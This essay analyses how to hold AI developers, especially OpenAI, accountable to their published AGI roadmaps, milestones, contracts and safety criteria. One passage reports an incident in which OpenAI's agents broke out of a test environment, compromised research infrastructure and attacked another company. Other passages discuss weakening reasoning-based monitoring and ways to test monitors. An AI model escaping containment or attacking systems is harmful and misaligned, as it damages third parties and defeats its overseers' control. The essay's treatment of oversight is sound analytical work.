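# Holding AI developers to their announced AGI plans

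## AGI roadmaps and what it means to hold a developer to one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond human ability over most of that range. Several large companies have made one or the other their stated goal, and some have published an AGI roadmap, which is a public account of how they intend to reach that goal and manage what follows.

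Most of these companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, writes of a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He concedes that they "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks of their most advanced models. A company that publishes a roadmap tells the public what to expect from it, but roadmaps tend to leave out details that people would need to hold the company to its plans.

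### What the companies mean by AGI

OpenAI alone has used two definitions of AGI. Its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, described it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

A system could meet one definition and fail the other, for instance by reasoning better than any person while lacking the reliability to work for a month without supervision. The Charter's definition is easier to test. With effort, one could list paid occupations and count those in which machines outperform people, after settling whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or their economic value. There is no agreed way to measure "generally smarter". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since argued in *An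 Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, which is a reason to doubt that a clear line exists. He argues that an AI system need only surpass enough human abilities to become very useful or very dangerous, and that as it surpasses more of them, people find it harder to tell how capable it is.

Other companies define AGI differently. In a September 2025 speech, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, said the goal of AGI is to free people from 80% of routine work, according to a summary in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Six weeks later, Wu told another conference that AGI was already a reality, zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*.

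The definition of AGI matters because developers' promises depend on it. A company that promises to do something when AGI is near, or once it arrives, can argue for years about whether that moment has come. By Wu's usage, that moment came in 2025.

### Roadmaps and the documents beside them

Only some of what developers publish about the future belongs in a roadmap. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers how the company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, selects safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its frameworks help to "translate broad commitments into operational practices". This is a fair description, since the roadmap contains the broad commitments and the framework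 covers what staff do with a particular model.

Frameworks are also more closely tied to the law than AGI roadmaps are. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Neither law requires a company to publish a plan for reaching AGI.

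A product plan covers what the company will build and sell. It is easy to confuse with an AGI roadmap because companies like to describe products as steps toward AGI. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had begun training its next large model, it presented the model as a stage on its "path to AGI", a phrase ITPro used in its headline, *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. Announcing a model commits the company to very little about how it will handle AGI. Wu's September speech combined the two even more closely. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports a three-phase path to superintelligence alongside a three-year, 380 billion yuan (US$52 billion) spending plan and a tenfold rise in data-centre energy use between 2022 and 2032. An outsider could check the spending and energy figures much more easily than the phases, which are what make the speech a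 roadmap.

Policy proposals are recommendations to governments or the whole industry. Lehane's essay, for example, asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules and endorses four California bills. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) released on June 3, 2026 is another example. Roadmaps often include such proposals in sentences that sound like undertakings. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, where aligning a system means getting it to pursue what people actually intend. This is a norm for everyone, presumably including OpenAI, but the company does not say there how it will show that it has met the norm.

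Readers can sort the statements in an AGI roadmap by who would have to act to make them true. If that is Congress or "the world", the developer has made a recommendation. If it later lobbies against that recommendation, critics can call it hypocritical, but it has not broken a promise about its own conduct.

### Who has published one

OpenAI has the longest record. In its Charter, the company promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer included this promise.

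*Planning for AGI and beyond* is longer and looser than the Charter. In it, OpenAI argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that institutions could adapt gradually while the stakes were low. It wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the world needed public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. It also cited its corporate structure as a safeguard, including a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit able to override commercial interests. Altman and Pachocki (2026) published the company's next full roadmap, *Built for broad benefit*, on June 8, 2026.

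The other large Western developers have each published something similar, though some of the documents are much more substantial than others. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, published *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. It sets out different research priorities for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, depending on how hard safety turns out to be. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), is a long technical paper that mainly describes a research programme against misuse and against AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, which Meta released in July 2025, is a short letter about giving everyone a superintelligent assistant. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, proposes very capable systems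 that stay within set limits and under human control.

*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) describes Wu's September speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelized superintelligence, a departure from the industry's usual caution. TechNode gives Wu's phases as general intelligence, then autonomous action, then systems that improve themselves. In November Wu instead listed intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence. To establish which stage Alibaba believes it has reached, a reader would need to know whether these are the same three stages under new names.

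### What accountability requires

People who want companies to keep to such plans usually ask for accountability, but the word is vague. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, his 2007 paper on the European Union, uses a narrower definition that lets an observer check whether accountability is present. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

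The account has to go to a specific forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Propaganda and information released to the general public do not qualify. The obligation to give an account can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a company's voluntary promise can start a relationship of accountability. Consequences need only be possible. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

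Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, responsibility and legal liability. Transparency is a precondition for accountability, but a company could publish every test result and still answer to nobody if no body had the task of reading the results and asking about them. Responsibility, in the sense of a willingness to act fairly and openly, is a virtue that an actor can have even without a forum to answer to. Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It arises where the forum is a court, but an ombudsman with no power to punish can also hold an agency to account. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed standards.

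Consultation also falls outside the definition, because it gives people a say before a decision, while accountability means someone asking afterwards whether the company did what it said. In 2023, for example, OpenAI wanted "public consultation for major decisions" about AGI.

Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise places it basically after the event. This is a problem for AGI, because a hearing held after developers lose control of a superintelligent system would not be much use. OpenAI itself worried in 2023 about situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. Bovens notes that actors who expect questions adjust their behaviour in advance, which helps in part. But the plan also needs intermediate steps, taken well before the dangerous point, for which a developer can answer while there is still time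 to correct the plan.

Bovens wrote about public bodies, and parts of his account fit AI companies imperfectly. A minister faces a parliament that already has the right to ask questions. An AI company faces investors, regulators, customers, staff and reporters, each with a different idea of good conduct; Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The reverse problem, of many hands, also applies. A large organisation's conduct results from so many decisions, by people who come and go, that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Courts often respond by holding the organisation itself to account, and that seems sensible for a roadmap too. Two executives signed OpenAI's June 2026 plan, but if both left, the public would still have reason to treat it as OpenAI's plan.

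### Five questions for any roadmap

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing the facts, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and being able to impose sanctions. Most of the questions one needs to ask about a developer's plan follow from these tasks and Bovens's definition.

1. What did the developer promise? A forum needs a standard to judge by, and with a roadmap the only standard available may be the developer's own wording.
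2. Who can see whether it kept the promise? The facts may lie in public view, or in computer systems and meeting notes that only employees can reach.
3. Who judges? Someone has to decide whether the conduct met the standard. If that is the developer, the relationship with a forum has collapsed into one party.
4. What follows from a breach? This covers fines and lawsuits, and also lost contracts, resignations and bad press.
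5. How may the developer change the plan?

The question about change has no direct counterpart in Bovens's definition. It arises because a developer writes the standard it is held to and can edit it at any time, whereas a defendant cannot edit the statute a court applies. If the developer may revise its roadmap quietly just before a deadline, good answers to the other questions do little to hold it to its plan. Some freedom to revise is still reasonable, since nobody in 2018 could have written a sound plan for the AI of 2026. The important questions are whether a revision leaves a record and whether the developer has to defend it to anyone.

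A plan can be specific without being verifiable. For example, a company might promise in exact terms never to use a certain kind of model internally, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it kept that promise.

### OpenAI's June 2026 plan

Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* opens by comparing AI to the electrification of rural America in the 1920s. Its theme is that AI should reach everyone and that power over it should not be concentrated in a few hands. It names three main goals. OpenAI will build an automated AI researcher that can take over more and more of the research process, with an internal expectation set for March 2028. It will speed up economic growth while working to ensure that people share widely in the gains, and it will give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The paper also says that powerful systems must remain safe, aligned with human intent and under human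 control, and that there should ultimately be an international organisation that helps to coordinate the leading AI efforts and can slow frontier development when needed.

OpenAI's goals set a clear direction, but they are too loosely defined to be easy to fail. Altman and Pachocki never define AGI in the plan, so almost any good assistant might count as a personal one. "Subject to human control" could mean that a person approves each important action, that staff can switch a system off, or only that people set its overall aims. Altman and Pachocki do not choose between these very different requirements or give a test for any of them. They say they have "long believed" that the international organisation should exist, but they do not undertake to fund it, to submit to it, or to slow down until it exists. The 2018 Charter was more exact on this point, because in it OpenAI promised to do something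 itself and at least roughly described the condition under which it would.

A statement of direction is arguably the wrong place to look for tests, which may belong in OpenAI's safety framework. But Altman and Pachocki do not mention the framework in the plan, and rules about dangerous capabilities could not show whether people were sharing widely in the economic gains. OpenAI is also still developing the operational side. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company calls them "an aspirational north star".

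Who can see whether OpenAI keeps to the plan depends on the goal. Anybody can observe whether the company offers cheap, capable assistants worldwide, and economists can argue about growth. Progress on the automated researcher is harder to check because the work happens inside the company, and only OpenAI knows how much of its research AI systems are doing. Altman and Pachocki say that public oversight matters, but they offer no reports, inspections or published measurements.

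In November 2026 Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity and proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among ten equally likely options. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one such metric and thanked OpenAI for releasing information to its own real disadvantage. Perplexity helps show how capable models are becoming, but it does not measure whether people control them.

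Altman and Pachocki do not say who would judge whether OpenAI has kept to its plan. The international organisation might take on that role, but it does not exist, and they describe its purpose as coordination among developers. Pachocki went further three months later in *An Alien Mind*, where he wants frameworks such as OpenAI's to develop into "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. None of them has that role yet, so for now OpenAI judges its own compliance.

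They attach no consequence to a breach either. In September, Pachocki and Lehane both wrote that OpenAI would hold back or stop work that it could not make safe enough. Such restraint might matter a great deal in practice, but the company would be imposing it on itself, based on its own judgment of the risk. The only outside consequence is embarrassment, which counts as a consequence in Bovens's scheme and is not trivial for a company that needs customers, recruits and political goodwill. But embarrassment only works if the breach is clear enough for people to agree that it happened, and a promise as loose as "subject to human control" makes that unlikely except in a disaster.

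The plan also contains no rule for changing it. The closest thing is Altman's (2026) promise in *Our principles*, published in April 2026, that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* read the same passage as reserving the right to change course. Both readings are correct, because the promise commits OpenAI to explaining changes but doesn't limit them. Altman made the promise about the principles, and it is unclear whether it extends to the June plan. By September, Pachocki had restated the first goal, "Build an automated AI researcher", as navigating the next period of AI progress by building one, working with it on alignment and finding ways for people to stay involved. Much of that was in the June explanation of the goal, so the change may only be one of emphasis.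 Pachocki introduced the list as what the two had outlined recently and did not mention the new wording.

OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, is somewhat firmer, at least in outline. In it, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles: the limits should be "evolving", and progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". He took this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.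 That seems too harsh about the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, something Altman and Pachocki did not do in June. But Downes has a point about the words "evolving" and "sufficient", because the principles will bind the developer only about as tightly as it wants until someone else decides what is sufficient and how fast the limits may evolve.

### Is a vague plan worth publishing?

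Some of the sternest critics of the AI companies think such documents are more than public relations. In late 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, wanted to broadcast "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish a plan, in a message written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger. The plan described OpenAI's approach to alignment research and was narrower than an AGI roadmap. It proposed, roughly, to use AI systems that were not yet well aligned to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had one and had said what it was, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan, even a secret one.

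The argument for writing a plan holds even if the plan doesn't come true. Writing one forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where it can notice that some conflict or that new evidence has undercut others. Publishing the plan lets outsiders check the assumptions too, and lets developers compete to have the most sensible plan. Bensinger accepts that a company may need to keep some parts vague, for example to avoid giving away technical insights, but a plan still has to be much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about it.

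A commenter under the post doubted that a company's silence about strategy shows it hasn't thought about it. The company might have thought hard without reaching a consensus or writing anything down. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to publish, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a company has done that thinking.

The case is stronger for research plans than for roadmaps like the June 2026 one. Other researchers can criticize a technical proposal as soon as it appears, whether or not the company ever carries it out, but a promise of human control gives them less to criticize. More exact promises also make it easier for critics to catch a company breaking one, so a developer that sees its rivals criticized for missed commitments has an incentive to make its next plan vaguer. Even so, if OpenAI had not published both documents, outsiders could not compare them and see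 that the June plan contains nothing like the Charter's earlier offer to stop competing.

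## Timelines and milestones

A roadmap's statements about the future commit the company to different degrees, so it helps to sort them into promises, targets, forecasts and aspirations.

A promise is a commitment to do, or not do, something within the speaker's power, and the speaker breaks it by acting otherwise. A target is a result the speaker is trying to reach, and a milestone is a target with a stated result and a date. A company misses a milestone when the date passes without the result. A miss is not always a failing, because the company may have tried hard and been unlucky, but the company should admit it and explain it. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen. It can turn out wrong, and it is dishonest if the speaker never believed it. An aspiration is something the speaker would like to see, with no date or measure, so a company cannot miss it, but can abandon it or act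 in ways that make it hard to take seriously.

OpenAI's statements include all four. Altman's April 2026 statement that "We envision a world with widespread flourishing" was an aspiration. So is the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, until OpenAI adds a date and a description of the product. In November 2025 the company forecast that AI systems would be capable of very small scientific discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. The 2026 prediction could hardly fail, because so little is needed to count as a "very small" discovery, but people could at least argue about whether the 2028 one came true.

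OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses AI in its own research. It promises that whenever OpenAI finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, the company will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" the work. OpenAI would break this promise if it made such a finding and carried on regardless. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had found to detect the breach.

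A statement that a developer calls a "commitment" may not be a promise. In the June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that "Our first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", which is an aspiration, since almost any AI company could say the same and none could fail at it. Altman had been more careful in an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025). He said the company had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, a total financial obligation of about $1.4 trillion. He described building another gigawatt every week as only an aspiration and said "we're not committing to this yet". Suppliers and investors might have relied on looser wording about infrastructure, whereas nobody signs contracts because a company says it will build AI "in service of humanity".

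### The research intern

OpenAI presented its best-known milestones as targets in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a lot of computing power to speed up its researchers meaningfully. By March 2028 it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher". Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called them plausible but added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a post on X in which Altman wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal" but thought it in the public interest to be open about it.

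Neither man gave a test for whether a system matches a human intern. Some interns need help every hour, while others produce publishable work. In March 2026 Pachocki partly clarified the goal, describing the intern as a system that could be given tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would rather have GPT-5.6, the newest model the company had announced, than a human intern. His comparison is a natural way to think about the question, but it reflects one employee's preference rather than a measurement of the model's ability.

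On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building a research intern "according to our measurements". It used the term to mean a system that could do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of its evidence concerned how heavily staff use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power than before. Staff were posting fewer requests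 in one of the main internal channels for technical support.

All this shows that researchers use agents a lot, but not how much research the agents get done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but OpenAI had called it effort, which an agent adds to even if it runs all night and finds nothing. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned against reading the figure as three additional researchers.

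The success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks staff gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At OpenAI's developer conference later in September, the research lead Tejal Patwardhan said that its models could now finish over a third of day-long research tasks without anyone stepping in (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The words "under human direction" allow for some help, but both figures are for tasks of about a day or less. The definition refers to tasks of a few days, and OpenAI's written account gave no comparable figure for those.

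OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements "and published the grade", in the words of Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026). It did not name an outside judge or refer to any test fixed beforehand. Pachocki had described tasks of "a few days" six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition to fit its results. But it never published how many tasks the system had to complete to pass, how often people could intervene, or who would pick the tasks. The September definition also left out the meaningful speed-up that Pachocki had mentioned in October. On that point, OpenAI wrote only that its findings were consistent with an impression many staff had.

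The claim is probably true on a modest reading of "intern". OpenAI also published more about its internal use of AI than it had to, called its own measurements preliminary, and argued that companies should be required to track such progress publicly. But OpenAI could hardly have failed, because it could have published the same definition and declared the same result even if agents had succeeded half as often.

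### Counting a "significant fraction"

The wording of the March 2028 milestone has changed more. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki described an "internal belief" that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its staff. The October target of full automation had become a forecast of partial automation, and a weak one, because no outcome can contradict the word "may". In September OpenAI again reported strong progress toward "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Anyone assessing the result in April 2028 would first have to choose which of these statements to use as the standard.

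If OpenAI chose the June wording, it could announce success simply by choosing how to count. With 3.1 days of agent time for each day of human labour, AI systems account for 3.1 out of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%. By that count, the fraction was already significant in August 2026, nineteen months early. If OpenAI counted day-long tasks that AI finishes alone, the share would be somewhat more than a third. If it counted decisions about which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up or deploy a system, the share would be close to zero, because OpenAI says that people still make those decisions.

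Agent time is especially easy to inflate. If staff doubled the number of agents they ran, the share would rise from 76% to 86%, even if the extra agents found nothing useful. The company could also change the result by redefining "researcher". In its September figures, the term covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Even an honest count of the tasks AI has taken over would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose AI instantly does a share *p* of the work researchers used to do, while people take as long as before on the rest. Research can then go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as before. If AI does half the work, the limit is a doubling, and if it does 90%, the limit is tenfold. OpenAI makes a related point when it warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the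 important bottlenecks.

### A milestone that outsiders could check

An outsider can mark a milestone true or false only if it has a measure, a baseline, a date and a judge. OpenAI could rewrite its March 2028 goal along these lines, with the exact numbers open to negotiation:

> By March 31, 2028, our AI systems will complete at least 50 of 100 research projects without human help. An outside evaluator will draw the projects at random from those our teams plan to start in January 2028, including only those it estimates would take a skilled researcher two to six weeks without AI. Before work begins, the evaluator will write down what counts as completing each project. Staff may step in only to stop unsafe behaviour, and a project fails if they do. The evaluator will run the same kind of test in January 2027 as a baseline, and will publish both results by April 30, 2028, whatever they are.

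Running more agents would help OpenAI here only if the agents finished more projects. The 2027 test would show how much had changed. Teams could still improve their chances by planning easier projects, so the evaluator, not OpenAI, estimates how long each project would take.

Chance could also easily move the result by ten projects in either direction if the systems' true success rate were 50%. A test with 30 projects would be cheaper, but the margin of error would grow to about 18 percentage points. The evaluator should report the margin of error, but 49 completed projects would still count as a miss.

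OpenAI now has outsiders who might do this work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. METR has already used internal data to estimate how much AI progress has sped up at Anthropic. The four groups' task at OpenAI is to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the company would have to add the milestone to it.

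The rewritten goal is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover choosing research questions, which may be the most important part of a researcher's job, and a system could meet it while contributing little to the company's best work. The narrower goal still seems better because a miss would be visible. Readers would know what OpenAI had set out to do, who could see the result and who would judge it, but not what would happen if OpenAI missed the goal or whether it could rewrite the goal in 2027.

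### The AGI clause

Milestones are harder to write when the result is AGI itself. When someone asked during the October livestream when AGI would happen, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He preferred to aim for an automated researcher and define what that meant. But OpenAI had already made one of its largest commercial contracts depend on the term "AGI".

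Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 on the understanding that it would get rights to sell "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in their contract, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The clause kept an investor from controlling AGI, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute that declaration for as long as possible.

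The Charter's phrase about "most economically valuable work" would not have settled such a dispute. Willison quotes a December 2024 news report, based on documents OpenAI gave investors, about a financial test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profits are measurable, but they have little to do with what people usually mean by AGI. A company could earn that much from ordinary software, or build a brilliant system and lose money on it. The test also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, not that they had already done so, so the parties could still have disagreed about projections.

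On the day of the October livestream, Microsoft (2025) announced a revised agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Several rights and payments depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service remained the only one selling access to OpenAI's models through an interface for developers, until AGI.
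- Microsoft kept its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Having a panel verify OpenAI's claim to have built AGI was an improvement, because neither company would make the final decision. But Microsoft's announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would apply. The published terms also left it to OpenAI to start the process, so the panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to say so.

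The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. In April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The payments were now limited by a date and a total sum instead of by AGI. Microsoft's licence through 2032 also became non-exclusive.

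GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reported that Altman had already told an interviewer, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The Amazon deal does contain a milestone, but the public filing leaves it blank. If the milestone is reached, Amazon must buy all its remaining shares in OpenAI, up to $35 billion worth, within five business days. Either company can ask a court to make the other comply, and Amazon's obligation to buy ends on December 31, 2028. So OpenAI can agree to a milestone with a deadline and a legal remedy when an investor wants one, though outsiders cannot see how precisely the companies worded it.

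Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on AGI as a trigger, even though Microsoft had lawyers, inside information and billions of dollars at stake. A developer that promises the public to do something "when AGI is near" has the same problem of definition, with no such investor behind the promise and usually no panel to resolve it. It would do better to name narrower events, such as AI systems passing the research test above.

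### Dates, haste and safety conditions

The case against firm dates is serious. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will work, so a research deadline is partly a guess, and Altman's remark about badly missed goals suggests that OpenAI knows this. A firm date may also do harm, because staff who need another month to test a system will find it harder to ask for one if the company has publicly announced when the system will be ready. If a developer builds a more capable AI a year late, the public may lose some benefits but may also be safer.

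There is a little evidence that a developer will pause work for safety even when a deadline is near. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Kahn reported that the pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The intern deadline was less than two months away at the time. But that deadline was a soft goal with no penalty for missing it, and OpenAI might have been less willing to pause if $35 billion had depended on meeting it.

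Milestones for dangerous capabilities are better tied to safety conditions than to dates. A developer might promise not to let AI systems run research projects without human review until outside evaluators have planted misbehaviour in test runs and found that the company's monitoring catches nearly all of it. The company can break this promise only by going ahead too soon, so it has no deadline to rush for and need not predict when its monitoring will pass the test.

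Pachocki wrote in September that scaling AI "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". Kahn reports that one of OpenAI's main ways of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable, and that Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. In November Altman and Brockman proposed that the first shared limit on superintelligence should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the right kind of condition. But, as Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the limit should sit, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen if one did not.

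A safety condition must also cover enough of the company's work. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but a condition on one model will do little to slow a whole research programme if researchers can switch to another.

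Developers under competitive pressure may also be as hasty in declaring a condition met as they would be in trying to meet a date. This is a good reason to have someone else run the test, but it doesn't favor dates, since a deadline adds time pressure to the same temptation.

Governments and workers need some idea of when an automated researcher might arrive, so OpenAI should keep publishing dates, but as forecasts, preferably with probabilities. Over many forecasts, outsiders could then check whether the events it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Firm dates make most sense for things a company controls. OpenAI says it plans to remain transparent about its progress toward AI that improves itself, but it has set no schedule for reporting that progress. It cannot know when a discovery will come, but it could promise quarterly reports of the figures it already collects.

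## Safety criteria for training, internal use and release

In its 2023 roadmap, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. It thought developers might at some point need an independent review before training a system, and that the most advanced of them might have to agree on how fast to increase the computing power used for new models. OpenAI did not specify what any of these standards should be.

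Nearly four years later, most of the existing criteria are company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first published safety frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Under European and Californian rules, the largest developers are now expected to have a framework, but each can choose its own thresholds. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman points out that laboratories agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety, but those standards have yet to be written. No public rule yet sets a measured capability level at which a developer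 must stop training.

### What a criterion has to contain

A safety criterion is a stated condition that a model must meet before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. A complete one has six parts:

1. The property measured, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems.
2. The test that measures it.
3. The threshold, which is the result that brings the rule into force.
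4. The safeguard that the developer must then have in place, and how well it must work.
5. The person who decides whether the safeguard is good enough.
6. The action that follows if it is not, such as halting the training run.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is a real example of a safety criterion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first applied it on September 1, 2026, to its Astra model. A model crosses the threshold if, with nobody directing it step by step, it can discover new weaknesses in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack through them. OpenAI ran its own evaluations to test for this ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff,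 recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI must not deploy the model.

Every part is there in some form, but "many", "well-protected" and "sufficiently" are so vague that two honest teams could look at the same results and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI still made an awkward announcement about its own model, which counts in the criterion's favour. But if OpenAI had decided that Astra fell just short, an outsider would have struggled to show that the company was wrong.

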